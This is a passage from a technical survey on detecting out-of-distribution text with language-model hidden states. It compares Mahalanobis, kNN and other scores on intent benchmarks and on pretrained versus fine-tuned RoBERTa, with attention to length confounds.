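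A separate test examined which part of the variance grows with $I$. The spread of token means within a category was larger where context provided more information, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.85 when there were more than ten categories. One model's information estimates also predicted the spread in a different model. But the within-token part, which makes up most of the variance, showed no such relationship. The floor therefore explains why collapse cannot be complete, but not why context accounts for 79% to 91% of the variance.

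### Category structure during pretraining

Public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show how the shares change. In the Pythia models, the category share started at about 3% and rose abruptly between training steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6% by steps 4,000 to 32,000. It later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. Pythia-1B was a clear exception, ending at 4.6%.

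Abrahao repeated the test on OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family, and the results met three of the four criteria set in advance. The category share was 0.2% before training, 20.1% after about a billion tokens, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion and 10.8% after 4 trillion. The within-token share fell during the early peak in category share and grew again afterward, while the models' predictions kept improving.

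In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also found reversals in the same model families. They tracked how many directions the hidden states effectively use. This number dropped at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold and later shrank, although the loss fell almost steadily. The measure ignores classes, so it does not confirm that category structure returned.

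Category structure in artificial languages can fade during training and not return. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on data in which every context had exactly one next token. In one language, the input might be a dark red small circle and the correct output "red circle". Hidden states first grouped by colour and shape, then moved toward a simplex ETF, in which "red circle" is no closer to "red square" than to "blue star". In a more complex language with nested phrases, traces of the categories remained.

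Those models made up to 10,000 passes through a small dataset. In real pretraining, most contexts also have a single observed continuation, because long passages rarely repeat, but the model trains on most of them only about once. The experiments show that next-token training can produce collapse when no context is ambiguous and training continues for long enough, but they don't show whether pretraining on natural text will end in collapse.

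### Unfinished collapse or stored context

The remaining variance may be unfinished collapse, in which case larger models and longer training should reduce it. The TinyStories results support this interpretation, subject to the problem with the measure. Architecture may also matter. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) reports that a modified attention step separated next-token classes more clearly, and interprets this as stronger collapse. Abrahao instead proposes that the variance stores context the model needs, so it should persist. The flat trend with size and the growth of the within-token share after the early peak fit this explanation better.

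Experiments with artificial sequences suggest that hidden states contain information about more than the next token. Balcells (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six language models sequences from 40 random processes, each of which moves between unobserved states. A linear function recovered the probabilities of those states from the models' hidden states, with peak $R^2$ values of 0.83 to 0.99. Two histories can make the same next symbol likely but different symbols likely later, so a model that tracks these probabilities must give the two histories different hidden states. The experiments show that hidden states contain information about context, but they do not measure how much of the variance in hidden states context explains in ordinary text.

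A detector can score a hidden state by its distance from a token's mean. If collapse is merely unfinished, this score should improve as models grow, because familiar hidden states would lie closer to their means. If the remaining variance instead stores context, a large distance may only indicate an uncommon context in familiar text.

Measurements of current models support the second expectation. In 13 of the 14 models, the average squared distance from a hidden state to the correct next token's mean (the within-token variance) is only 9% to 21% smaller than that to the overall mean (the total variance). Token means can also blend different uses of a word. In one TinyStories model, 13 of 15 words with several meanings, including "bank" and "wave", had means closer to the centre than the average token's. Replacing the means with the head's weight vectors, as Liu and colleagues do for generated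 text, is not clearly safer, because Wu and Papyan found no tendency for these vectors and the means to align better in larger models.

Stored context could still help a detector that accounts for the shape of the spread, as Mahalanobis distance and kNN do, because text from another domain may differ in those directions. Directions with little variance can matter too. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions of greatest variance from OLMo-2-7B's representations, accuracy on science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 15.5%.

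Abrahao tried a detector based on distances from category means. It first appeared to work well, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97 on whole documents. But only about 500 common tokens had precomputed distances. All other tokens received a fixed value, and the unfamiliar documents contained more of them. When the detector scored only the common tokens, AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.45, meaning unfamiliar documents tended to lie closer to the category means than familiar ones did.

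## Benchmark tests on unseen intents after fine-tuning

The main evidence that fine-tuning helps geometric detection comes from intent classifiers. In 2021, Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned transformers on requests to voice assistants and chatbots and found that Mahalanobis distance detected unsupported requests better than any other score they tried. In later benchmarks, the task was much harder when the unseen intents closely resembled the known ones.

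### The 2021 results

CLINC150's test set contains 4,500 supported requests and 1,000 unsupported ones, which serve as the unfamiliar text. ROSTD's unfamiliar texts are mostly subjective, vague or overly emotional remarks. For SNIPS, the unfamiliar text comes from the withheld intents, and Podolskiy and colleagues averaged the results over random splits.

The simplest model was a bag of words, which represents a text only by the words it contains. The others were two older neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM (which reads a text word by word), and the transformers BERT and RoBERTa in several sizes. The detection methods were softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance, and a likelihood ratio, the previous best method for dialogue data. The likelihood ratio compares how well two language models predict a request, one trained on the known requests and the other on noisy copies of them. The table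 shows AUROCs averaged over ten runs.

| Model and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, softmax confidence | 0.915 | 0.942 | 0.924 |
| LSTM, softmax confidence | 0.909 | 0.737 | 0.817 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.914 | 0.977 | 0.835 |
| CNN, softmax confidence | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.937 |
| CNN, Mahalanobis distance | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.871 |
| RoBERTa, softmax confidence | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.953 |
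| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.998 | 0.976 |

On CLINC150, replacing the CNN with RoBERTa improved detection more than replacing softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance. Switching to RoBERTa lowered FPR95 from 24.4% to 12.5%, and then switching to Mahalanobis distance lowered it to 7.3%. On SNIPS, the results depended heavily on which intents were left out of training. RoBERTa's FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance averaged 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points.

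Larger transformers were better at detecting unseen intents on CLINC150. RoBERTa also did better than BERT, and Podolskiy and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining data. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, made detection worse with softmax confidence but not with Mahalanobis distance.

All the transformers in the table were fine-tuned, so these scores do not show how much fine-tuning contributed. The paper's evidence on that comes from an analysis of individual directions in the hidden states.

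### Where unsupported requests stand out

Podolskiy and colleagues tested the idea behind partial Mahalanobis distance, that unsupported requests deviate unusually far outside the main directions of the known data. They split the Mahalanobis distance of every CLINC150 test request into its terms, one per principal component. They drew the terms as a heat map with one row per request and the components ordered from largest to smallest variance, and marked the 150th component because there are 150 intents.

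In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, known and unsupported requests differed clearly after the 150th component. The same maps for RoBERTa before fine-tuning and for the trained CNN showed a faint difference in one case and an almost invisible one in the other. The figure's caption describes the later values as lower for unsupported requests, but they should be higher according to the paper's explanation.

Small deviations are enough to detect an unsupported request if they occur in many components. A model with 768 dimensions has 618 components after the 150th. Each component's term averages 1 for known requests, so the sum averages 618. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, the threshold that accepts 95% of known requests is about 677. An unsupported request exceeds this threshold if its terms average 1.1.

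In the worked example of the distance scores, point $A$ lay outside the main directions of the known data and point $B$ lay halfway between two classes. The heat map suggests that many unsupported requests resemble $A$. Softmax confidence cannot detect a purely $A$-like deviation in a collapsed network, but it still reached 0.971, so some requests must also resemble $B$.

### Which distance, and how much data

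The full, marginal and partial versions of Mahalanobis distance performed about equally well, and far better than Euclidean distance. Since the marginal version treats the space between classes as familiar, its success is further evidence that much of the signal lies outside the class directions. The marginal and partial versions were also more stable with less training data.

Mahalanobis distance can fail when there is little data to estimate the covariance matrix, even if the hidden states are good. Talur and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples for each of ROSTD's 12 intents. When they estimated the covariance from those 60 requests, AUROC was only 0.850. With the same kind of model but a covariance estimated from all 30,000 training requests, AUROC rose to 0.989. Most of the gain came from the first 400 requests.

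A developer with only 60 requests cannot do this, but shrinkage recovers part of the loss. In a separate set of 20 runs with five examples per intent, shrinkage raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.851 to 0.944 on ROSTD and from 0.766 to 0.902 on SNIPS. Softmax confidence scored 0.921 and 0.893, so Mahalanobis distance outperformed it only with shrinkage.

The advantage of a stretched boundary over a round one also depends on training. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, train BERT with a contrastive loss and then learn a matrix $A_k$ for each class. They accept a vector $z$ if

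$$\|A_k(z-c_k)\| \leq \Delta_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the mean of the nearest class and $\Delta_k$ is the average distance of that class's training examples from it. The squared left side is a Mahalanobis distance with $A_k^\top A_k$ in place of the inverse covariance. On CLINC150, these ellipsoids beat the best spherical boundaries by only 0.9 to 1.9 points of F1, a measure of classification quality. Contrastive training and vectors of equal length may have made the clusters rounder, which would leave less for the matrix to correct.

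### Errors and the risk of overfitting

Some of the worst errors on CLINC150 came from faults in the data. For example, the dataset labels a request for today's weather forecast as unsupported, although weather is one of its intents. Other errors involved closely related requests, such as when the model mistook a question about an actress's age for one about the assistant's age.

Related intents also explain the wide spread of results on SNIPS. Detection is difficult when the training data include the intent for finding film screenings but not the one for finding creative works, because the remaining intents do not help the model distinguish the two. On ROSTD, some errors arose because test requests with known intents used different words from those in the training set.

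Podolskiy and colleagues warn that the method depends on the geometry of the hidden states, and that overfitting could spoil this geometry if the same model also serves as the classifier. They did not test how much training would cause this. Their warning is consistent with the finding that collapsing networks tend to cluster training examples more tightly than new ones.

### Withheld intents are harder

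The strong result on CLINC150 depends on its set of unsupported requests. Cho, Park and colleagues classify that set as far-OOD in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (2022), because other researchers checked it manually and found it largely unrelated to the supported intents. For a harder test, Cho, Park and colleagues withheld half of the intents in a dataset and used them as the unfamiliar text.

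BERT with Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.917 and an FPR95 of 39.3% on the withheld CLINC150 intents. In the 2021 experiments, the same combination had reached 0.973 and 12.5% on the original unsupported requests. On Banking77, a set of customer banking questions with 77 intents, its AUROC was 0.886 and its FPR95 was 56.2%. At that rate, a bank's assistant that accepted 95% of supported questions would also accept more than half of the unsupported ones.

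Mahalanobis distance also had no advantage here over a simpler score, the cosine similarity to the closest training request, which gave AUROCs of 0.921 and 0.886. Changing the training helped more than changing the score. Cho and colleagues used a contrastive loss on a combination of all BERT's layers, which raised AUROC on CLINC150 to 0.949 with the cosine score and cut FPR95 to 26.6%.

Unsupported requests are also harder to detect when there are more known intents, because the extra classes leave less empty space in which a new intent can stand out. When Talur and colleagues increased the number of known intents from 3 to 20, the distance from an unsupported request to the nearest class mean fell by 20%. With all 150 intents, it fell by 37% and detection became worse. This does not contradict the prediction that fine-tuning helps more when there are many classes, because they did not compare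 their models with untuned ones.

### Is fine-tuning necessary?

Two recent studies suggest that large decoders need fine-tuning for this task. Zou and colleagues fitted their ellipsoids to hidden states from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using 19 of Banking77's intents. Fine-tuning on the known intents raised F1, averaged over the known classes and the unknown one, from 0.248 to 0.738, but the much smaller BERT reached 0.778.

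The other study, *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applied Mahalanobis distance to an untuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. With 38 Banking77 intents as known and 39 as unfamiliar, AUROC was 0.671, well below the 0.886 for fine-tuned BERT, although the splits and models differ. A linear classifier trained on the untuned model's hidden states for both supported and unsupported requests reached 0.958, so those states did contain the necessary information. Mahalanobis distance is computed without examples of unsupported requests, so it cannot use them to identify which directions matter.

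*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) used MiniLM, a small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters that had already been trained to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors. Without tuning it further, Xu, Kang and Lü split each intent into two clusters and measured a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between dimensions. Their detector had a higher F1 on unfamiliar requests than every listed baseline in all nine tests, which covered CLINC150, Banking77 and StackOverflow, a set of programming questions.

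The comparison has several weaknesses. Most of the baseline scores for CLINC150 are identical to those in a 2025 paper that divided the data differently, so they probably come from earlier runs. Xu and colleagues also used some unfamiliar requests to choose the boundary width. On CLINC150, they set each boundary at the average distance plus half a standard deviation, which would exclude about 31% of a cluster's own examples if the distances were normally distributed. With three quarters of the intents known, their method's F1 on unfamiliar requests was 0.871, against 0.860 for the best baseline, but its F1 on known intents was only 0.663, against 0.884.

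*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) avoided this loss on known intents. It kept two sentence encoders fixed and trained a small classifier on top of them, using artificial outliers and unrelated questions as examples of unfamiliar text. In the same setting, F1 was 0.925 on unfamiliar requests and 0.932 on known intents. Earlier training on sentence meaning can therefore produce a useful geometry without fine-tuning the encoder on the intents themselves.

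### Why F1 scores are hard to compare

Many recent intent benchmarks report F1 instead of AUROC. For unfamiliar requests, F1 combines recall, the share of them that the detector rejects, with precision, the share of its rejections that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Unlike AUROC, F1 for the unfamiliar class depends on how common unfamiliar requests are. When a quarter of CLINC150's intents are known, Rashwan and colleagues' test set has 1,140 known requests and 4,560 unfamiliar ones. A system that labelled every request unfamiliar would score 0.889, while one of their baselines, which combines Mahalanobis distances from different layers, scored 0.849. With three quarters of the intents known, labelling every request unfamiliar would score about 0.58, so a fall in F1 as known intents are added does not by itself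 mean that detection has become harder.

*OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem, because its tests included only about as many unfamiliar texts as there are examples of one large intent. Its open-source software uses marginal Mahalanobis distance for fine-tuned classifiers, and its F1 on unfamiliar text was 0.433 on Banking77 and 0.761 on SNIPS. With so few unfamiliar texts, F1 can be low even for a good detector. If 20 of 720 requests are unfamiliar, a detector that catches all 20 and wrongly rejects 5% of the others has an F1 of 0.53. The software also sets its threshold using strings of random letters, which may be a poor guide to real requests.

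Recall alone can also mislead. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model given the list of CLINC150 intents but no training examples, with a RoBERTa classifier that has an extra "unsupported" class. Claude caught 85.6% of the unsupported requests and RoBERTa caught 58.1%. Their F1 scores imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 3.5% of the supported requests and RoBERTa only about 0.2%, so RoBERTa was much less likely to reject requests of either kind. The 2021 detector caught 92.7% of the same unsupported requests at a false-rejection rate of 5%, so it remains competitive on this test with a prompted model from 2025, though newer models may do better. RoBERTa also took only 2.4 milliseconds per request, while Claude took 981.

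### Nearly all the texts are short requests

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) still uses ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150 to test whether untuned decoders can detect unfamiliar text close to the known data. The texts in these benchmarks are very similar in form. They average 8 to 12 words in CLINC150, Banking77 and StackOverflow, and Rashwan and colleagues note that their own tests cover only single English messages.

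Some of the tests are also easy. When Podolskiy and colleagues merged ROSTD's 12 intents into three, a bag-of-words method reached an AUROC of 0.980, so vocabulary alone was nearly enough to identify the unfamiliar remarks.

Known and unfamiliar texts share a format in these benchmarks, so a model's score depends on how well it separates intents and barely drops if it loses information about style or source. The benchmarks cannot show whether a fine-tuned model would still recognise a news article or a book review as unfamiliar, and pretrained features often outperform fine-tuned ones in direct comparisons under domain shift. Arshinov and colleagues include text from a second dataset, but it also consists of requests to assistants, and they report a single score for all types of unfamiliar text.

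## Direct comparisons of pretrained and fine-tuned features

Most intent benchmarks test only fine-tuned models, so they cannot show how much fine-tuning contributes. Measuring that requires computing the same score on the same model before and after fine-tuning. Two studies from 2023 did this with RoBERTa-base (12 layers, about 125 million parameters). Both found that fine-tuning improved the detection of unseen classes but made domain shift harder to detect. The harm seems real, but the tests probably exaggerate it because many of the texts from other domains also differed greatly in length.

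### Newsgroups, film reviews and news categories

Uppaal and colleagues used newsgroup posts on 20 subjects as ID data and seven other text collections as OOD data. They also paired IMDB film reviews with film-review sentences from SST-2. For unseen-class shift, they split a news dataset's 41 categories into 17 known ones, such as politics and crime, and 24 unfamiliar ones, such as sports and travel.

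The table compares the pretrained model with the same model after ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, using Mahalanobis distance.

| ID data | OOD data | Pretrained AUROC | Pretrained FPR95 | Fine-tuned AUROC | Fine-tuned FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups | SST-2 sentences | 1.000 | 0% | 0.981 | 8.7% |
| Newsgroups | MNLI (inference) | 1.000 | 0% | 0.968 | 16.6% |
| Newsgroups | RTE (inference) | 1.000 | 0% | 0.945 | 28.5% |
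| Newsgroups | IMDB reviews | 0.990 | 1.2% | 0.961 | 20.6% |
| Newsgroups | Multi30K (image captions) | 1.000 | 0% | 0.962 | 17.5% |
| Newsgroups | News categories | 1.000 | 0% | 0.957 | 23.4% |
| Newsgroups | CLINC150's unsupported requests | 1.000 | 0% | 0.964 | 18.9% |
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 sentences | 0.996 | 0.4% | 0.893 | 61.8% |
| Known news categories | Unseen news categories | 0.550 | 93.9% | 0.877 | 46.7% |

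The gap on RTE remained with other ways of fine-tuning. Adding a supervised contrastive loss gave the best FPR95 of the three methods, 24.8%, and continuing RoBERTa's original pretraining on the newsgroup posts before fine-tuning gave the worst, 35.2%.

On unseen news categories the order reversed, and the pretrained model did little better than guessing with Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC was 0.550, compared with 0.816 using kNN. One likely reason is that the pretrained class means almost coincide, so Mahalanobis distance treats the known news as one large group, while kNN can still use small clusters of articles on similar topics. Even so, kNN accepted 84.5% of articles from unseen categories at the usual threshold, compared with 46.5% after fine-tuning.

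The choice of score can matter just as much for a fine-tuned model. Uppaal and colleagues also tested a contrastive training method that Zhou, Liu and Chen proposed in 2021. With newsgroup posts as ID data and SST-2 sentences as OOD data, its FPR95 was 1.5% with Mahalanobis distance but 71.3% with kNN.

For unseen news categories, the main table gives the same eight numbers for ordinary and contrastive fine-tuning, in both the preprint and the conference version. The row for ordinary fine-tuning is probably a copy of the contrastive row, because an appendix lists different Mahalanobis AUROCs for the two, 0.887 for ordinary and 0.877 for contrastive fine-tuning. Using the appendix figures hardly changes the comparison with the pretrained model, because they give ordinary fine-tuning a slightly better AUROC than the main table does but a slightly worse FPR95, 47.9% instead of 46.7%.

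The paper's main results come from single runs. As evidence that these results are stable, it cites averages over three runs on two dataset pairs. But all 48 averages for fine-tuned models match the single-run figures to the third decimal place. Separate training runs are very unlikely to agree this closely, so the averages don't show how much the results vary.

### One cluster or many

Uppaal and colleagues explain the reversal in terms of clusters. Before fine-tuning, the texts from each source form a separate cluster. Unseen news categories lie inside the cluster of known news because they share its source. Fine-tuning then splits the in-distribution cluster into one cluster per class. The model maps a text from another source towards the classes it most resembles, which places the text between their clusters.

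The kNN results support the claim that fine-tuning splits the ID data into separate class clusters. With newsgroup posts as ID data and RTE as OOD data, kNN on fine-tuned features worked well until the neighbour's rank $m$ reached the size of a class, about 400 to 600 posts. Beyond that, an ID post's $m$-th neighbour belongs to another class and is far away, as it is for an OOD post. On pretrained features, kNN continued to work at larger values of $m$, as one would expect if the posts form a single cluster.

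The explanation is less convincing about where OOD texts land. A text halfway between two tight clusters is far from both class means, like point $B$ in the worked example, so a detector using Mahalanobis distance rejects it. Detection fails only when an OOD text lands about as close to a cluster as familiar texts do. In the other 2023 study, Chen and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions and found IMDB reviews almost indistinguishable from SST-2 sentences after fine-tuning on SST-2. Two-dimensional plots like these distort distances, so error rates are better evidence.

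Uppaal and colleagues also measured the gap between ID and OOD texts directly. If $\theta(x)$ is the angle between a text's vector and the closest class mean, their ID-OOD separability is in effect

$$\operatorname{Ave}_{x \in \text{OOD}}\,\theta(x) \;-\; \operatorname{Ave}_{x \in \text{ID}}\,\theta(x).$$

For unseen news categories, the gap was 0.14 degrees in the pretrained model and 12.2 degrees after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. Part of this increase comes from fine-tuning spreading all the vectors out. Dividing the gap by the average angle between a text and its own class mean corrects for that. The corrected gap still grows from 1.5% to 36%, so fine-tuning did make unseen categories stand out.

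However, greater separability doesn't guarantee better detection. On IMDB against SST-2, separability rose from 8.4 to 15.8 degrees between the first and tenth epochs, but FPR95 also rose, from 25.4% to 61.8%. This can happen because separability compares averages. If some OOD texts move very far away while others move into a class cluster, the average gap can grow even though more OOD texts are accepted as in-distribution.

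### Eight dataset pairs with repeated runs

Chen and colleagues studied the same question on eight dataset pairs and averaged their results over five random seeds. They fine-tuned for up to five epochs and kept the version that classified held-out ID texts best. Their four domain-shift pairs keep the task but change the source of the text. Two use SST-2 and IMDB, and the other two use Twitter posts and Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw dataset to detect toxic language. The unseen-class pairs withhold news categories or use the unfamiliar requests in ROSTD and CLINC150. Chen and colleagues report an error rate called FAR95, which they define the same way as FPR95.

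The table gives this rate for Mahalanobis distance, along with the average number of tokens in the ID and OOD texts.

| ID data | OOD data | ID length | OOD length | Pretrained FPR95 | Fine-tuned FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 19 | 230 | 0.01% | 91.3% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 230 | 19 | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Twitter | Jigsaw | 17 | 68 | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 68 | 17 | 73.7% | 96.3% |
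| News Category | Unseen categories | 30 | 29 | 90.1% | 58.2% |
| AGNews | Unseen categories | 23 | 21 | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| ROSTD | Unfamiliar requests | 7 | 7 | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| CLINC150 | Unsupported requests | 8 | 9 | 73.3% | 12.3% |

Under domain shift, the average was 29.9% for pretrained features and 81.0% for fine-tuned ones. Under unseen-class shift, it was 70.7% for pretrained features and 33.9% for fine-tuned ones. The difference had the same direction for every pair within each kind of shift, and kNN gave the same direction in all eight cases. The two studies also agree closely on IMDB against SST-2, the only pair for which both report separate figures. Pretrained features had an AUROC of 0.996 in one study and 0.988 in the other, and fine-tuned features had 0.893 and 0.909, respectively.

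A random detector would accept 95% of OOD texts at this threshold, so the model fine-tuned on Jigsaw was no better than chance by this measure. Its AUROC was still 0.624. The fine-tuned AUROC averaged 0.723 across the four domain-shift pairs, so fine-tuning had not removed all information about the source.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models. The table gives average FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance.

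| Model | Domain shift, pretrained | Domain shift, fine-tuned | Unseen classes, pretrained | Unseen classes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 60.6% | 85.1% | 75.0% | 33.1% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 29.9% | 81.0% | 70.7% | 33.9% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 58.7% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 34.6% |

The reversal holds for all three models, but the advantage of pretrained features under domain shift is only about half as large for BERT and the larger RoBERTa. Results vary widely across models with pretrained features but are nearly the same after fine-tuning. A developer who relies on pretrained features therefore has more reason to test several models, and cannot assume that a larger one will do better.

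The choice of vector also accounts for part of the pretrained model's weakness on unseen classes. The results above use the opening marker's vector, which summarises a sentence poorly before fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues averaged the token vectors of RoBERTa's first and last layers, the pretrained FPR95 on unseen classes fell from 70.7% to 47.5%, which removed more than half of the gap to the fine-tuned model. Under domain shift, the same change raised FPR95 from 29.9% to 36.0%. Uppaal and colleagues found almost no difference between the marker's vector and an average over tokens, but they compared the two on the newsgroup pairs, where the pretrained model was already nearly perfect.

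### How much of the result is length

In their title, Uppaal and colleagues call pretrained models "near perfect" at out-of-domain detection. The results that best fit this description come from pairs of datasets in which one has much longer texts than the other. IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as SST-2 sentences, and Chen and colleagues note that length distinguishes the two sets well. Newsgroup posts average 289 tokens, while the image captions average 13 and the RTE texts 48. Counting tokens alone could probably detect most of these OOD texts, but neither study reports such a baseline.

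Length may even be the main reason for treating some of these pairs as different distributions. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) observes that SST-2 counts as OOD for IMDB if length matters, but that the two could also count as the same distribution because both contain film reviews labeled positive or negative.

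The pretrained model did much worse on Twitter and Jigsaw, where the average lengths differ by a factor of four. It accepted 44.4% of the Wikipedia comments when tweets were the ID data, and 73.7% of the tweets when the comments were the ID data. The rates may differ because many Wikipedia comments are as short as a tweet, but few tweets are as long as a typical comment.

A further experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used either newsgroup posts or SST-2 sentences as ID data and took most of the OOD texts from the same five collections, whose average lengths range from 10 to 48 tokens. These averages are all far below that of newsgroup posts, but four are close to the SST-2 average of 19. The pretrained model's average FPR95 was 0.01% with newsgroup posts as ID data and 35.8% with SST-2. Length is the obvious explanation, although newsgroup posts also have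 a distinctive format and style.

The pretrained model still has an advantage when lengths are similar. In the SST-2 half of that experiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised FPR95 from 35.8% to 48.8% with Mahalanobis distance and from 41.6% to 63.7% with kNN. Uppaal and colleagues used newsgroup and IMDB texts that are also similar in length, averaging 289 and 230 tokens, and truncated every input at 256 tokens. Their pretrained model accepted 1.2% of the reviews, while their fine-tuned model accepted 20.6%. Differences in average length therefore cannot explain the whole effect, but they probably make it look larger and more reliable than it is.

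By contrast, the average lengths of the ID and OOD texts differ by at most two tokens in all four of Chen and colleagues' unseen-class pairs. Length therefore helps a pretrained model that partly relies on it in most of the domain-shift tests, but not in the unseen-class tests.

A stricter test would match the lengths of individual texts. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) did this for a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, without fine-tuning it. The experiment grouped inputs by token count and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each group. Matching lowered the AUROC of one score based on the model's internal states from 0.919 to 0.530 for detecting spam text messages, and from 0.836 to 0.455 for detecting attempts to jailbreak a chatbot.

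Other scores improved after length matching. A distance computed from how the internal states change between layers rose from 0.828 to 0.848 on spam, and a third score rose from 0.528 to 0.805. However, matching also changes which texts remain in the test, and only 30% of the usable spam data remained for the distance score. The results show that a high AUROC on texts of unequal length can disappear entirely once lengths are matched, but not how far RoBERTa's figures would fall, because Saghir's scores differ from those in the 2023 studies.

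Extra length doesn't always make text look unfamiliar. One challenge set in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* contains inference examples with repetitive filler added. A detector based on GPT-2's predictions did worse than chance on it because the repetition was easy to predict. A length-matched comparison of pretrained and fine-tuned features is needed to show how much of the domain-shift result remains.

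### The same texts with different reference data

Both studies used the 1,000 unsupported requests in CLINC150 as OOD texts. Uppaal and colleagues compared these requests with newsgroup posts, while Chen and colleagues compared them with CLINC150's supported requests. The first comparison is a case of domain shift, and the second is close to unseen-class shift. The table gives FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance.

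| ID data | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on the ID data |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0% | 18.9% |
| CLINC150's supported requests | 73.3% | 12.3% |

Pretrained features distinguish a short request from a newsgroup post very well, but they often fail to distinguish two short requests with different purposes, so they are not better or worse at detecting these requests in general.

This also resolves the apparent conflict with the intent benchmarks. Podolskiy and colleagues reported strong results for fine-tuned transformers on CLINC150 and ROSTD but no detection scores for the same models before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues made that comparison and found that fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.827 to 0.976 on CLINC150 and from 0.952 to 0.997 on ROSTD. The smaller gain on ROSTD makes sense because its unfamiliar remarks use different words from the known requests, so they already stand out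 before fine-tuning. The good results of some untuned sentence encoders are consistent with this pattern, since their developers had already trained them on sentence meaning.

The results fit the prediction that domain shift should be hardest to detect for classifiers with few classes. After ordinary fine-tuning, FPR95 was between 8.7% and 28.5% with 20 newsgroup subjects, but between 47.8% and 96.3% for the two-class sentiment and toxicity models. The results give weaker support to the prediction that fine-tuning should help most with unseen classes when there are many known ones. Among Chen and colleagues' four unseen-class datasets, FPR95 fell most on CLINC150, which has 150 intents, but AUROC rose most on News Category, which had only five known categories.

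The number of classes also weakens the comparison. Chen and colleagues' four domain-shift pairs all use two-class models, while their unseen-class datasets have between four and 150 known classes. Neither study tests the same fine-tuned classifier on both kinds of shift. The newsgroup results partly separate the effect of the type of shift from that of the number of classes, since pretrained features performed better under domain shift even with 20 classes. A cleaner experiment would train one classifier and test it on unseen classes and on texts of the same length from another source.

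### Evidence from newer models

Recent tests of untuned models don't include fine-tuned models for comparison. In several of Saghir's experiments, the ID and OOD texts come from the same source and differ only in kind, such as ordinary and hateful tweets. When the tweets were matched for length, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, so it tended to rank hateful tweets as more familiar than ordinary ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features did contain relevant information.

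Saghir explains the reversed ranking by splitting the average squared distance of a group into two parts. If the group has mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, and the detector measures distance from a reference mean $\mu$ with a weight matrix $P$, then

$$\operatorname{Ave}\,(z-\mu)^\top P\,(z-\mu) = (\nu-\mu)^\top P\,(\nu-\mu) + \operatorname{tr}(PC).$$

The first term is the distance of the group's centre and the second is the group's spread. Suppose ordinary tweets have a centre term of 0 and a spread of 9, while hateful tweets have a centre term of 1 and a spread of 4. The average squared distance is 5 for hateful tweets and 9 for ordinary tweets, even though the hateful tweets' centre is farther away. Saghir found this pattern in the hateful tweets and in toxic chatbot conversations. When an artificial adjustment gave both groups the same spread, AUROC on the tweets rose to 0.545. The adjustment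 requires labelled examples of OOD text, so a real detector couldn't use it.

This failure resembles the pretrained RoBERTa's near-chance result on unseen news categories, but larger models may do better. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested untuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on CLINC150 and on distinguishing SST sentences from text from other sources. They compared marginal Mahalanobis distance with a detector based on the local shape of the data. Average AUROC improved with model size for both detectors, and the difference between them became negligible. With the older BERT, the local detector did better on CLINC150 and Mahalanobis distance on SST.

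Barkley and colleagues conclude that models can detect unfamiliar inputs well without labels or fine-tuning. For images, their untuned model reached an AUROC of 0.943 on a difficult test where the unseen classes resemble the known ones, close to the results of fine-tuned models in earlier work. They did not include a fine-tuned Qwen3 in their language experiments, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would still help a model of that size detect unseen intents.

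## Experiments on why fine-tuning erodes detection, and on remedies

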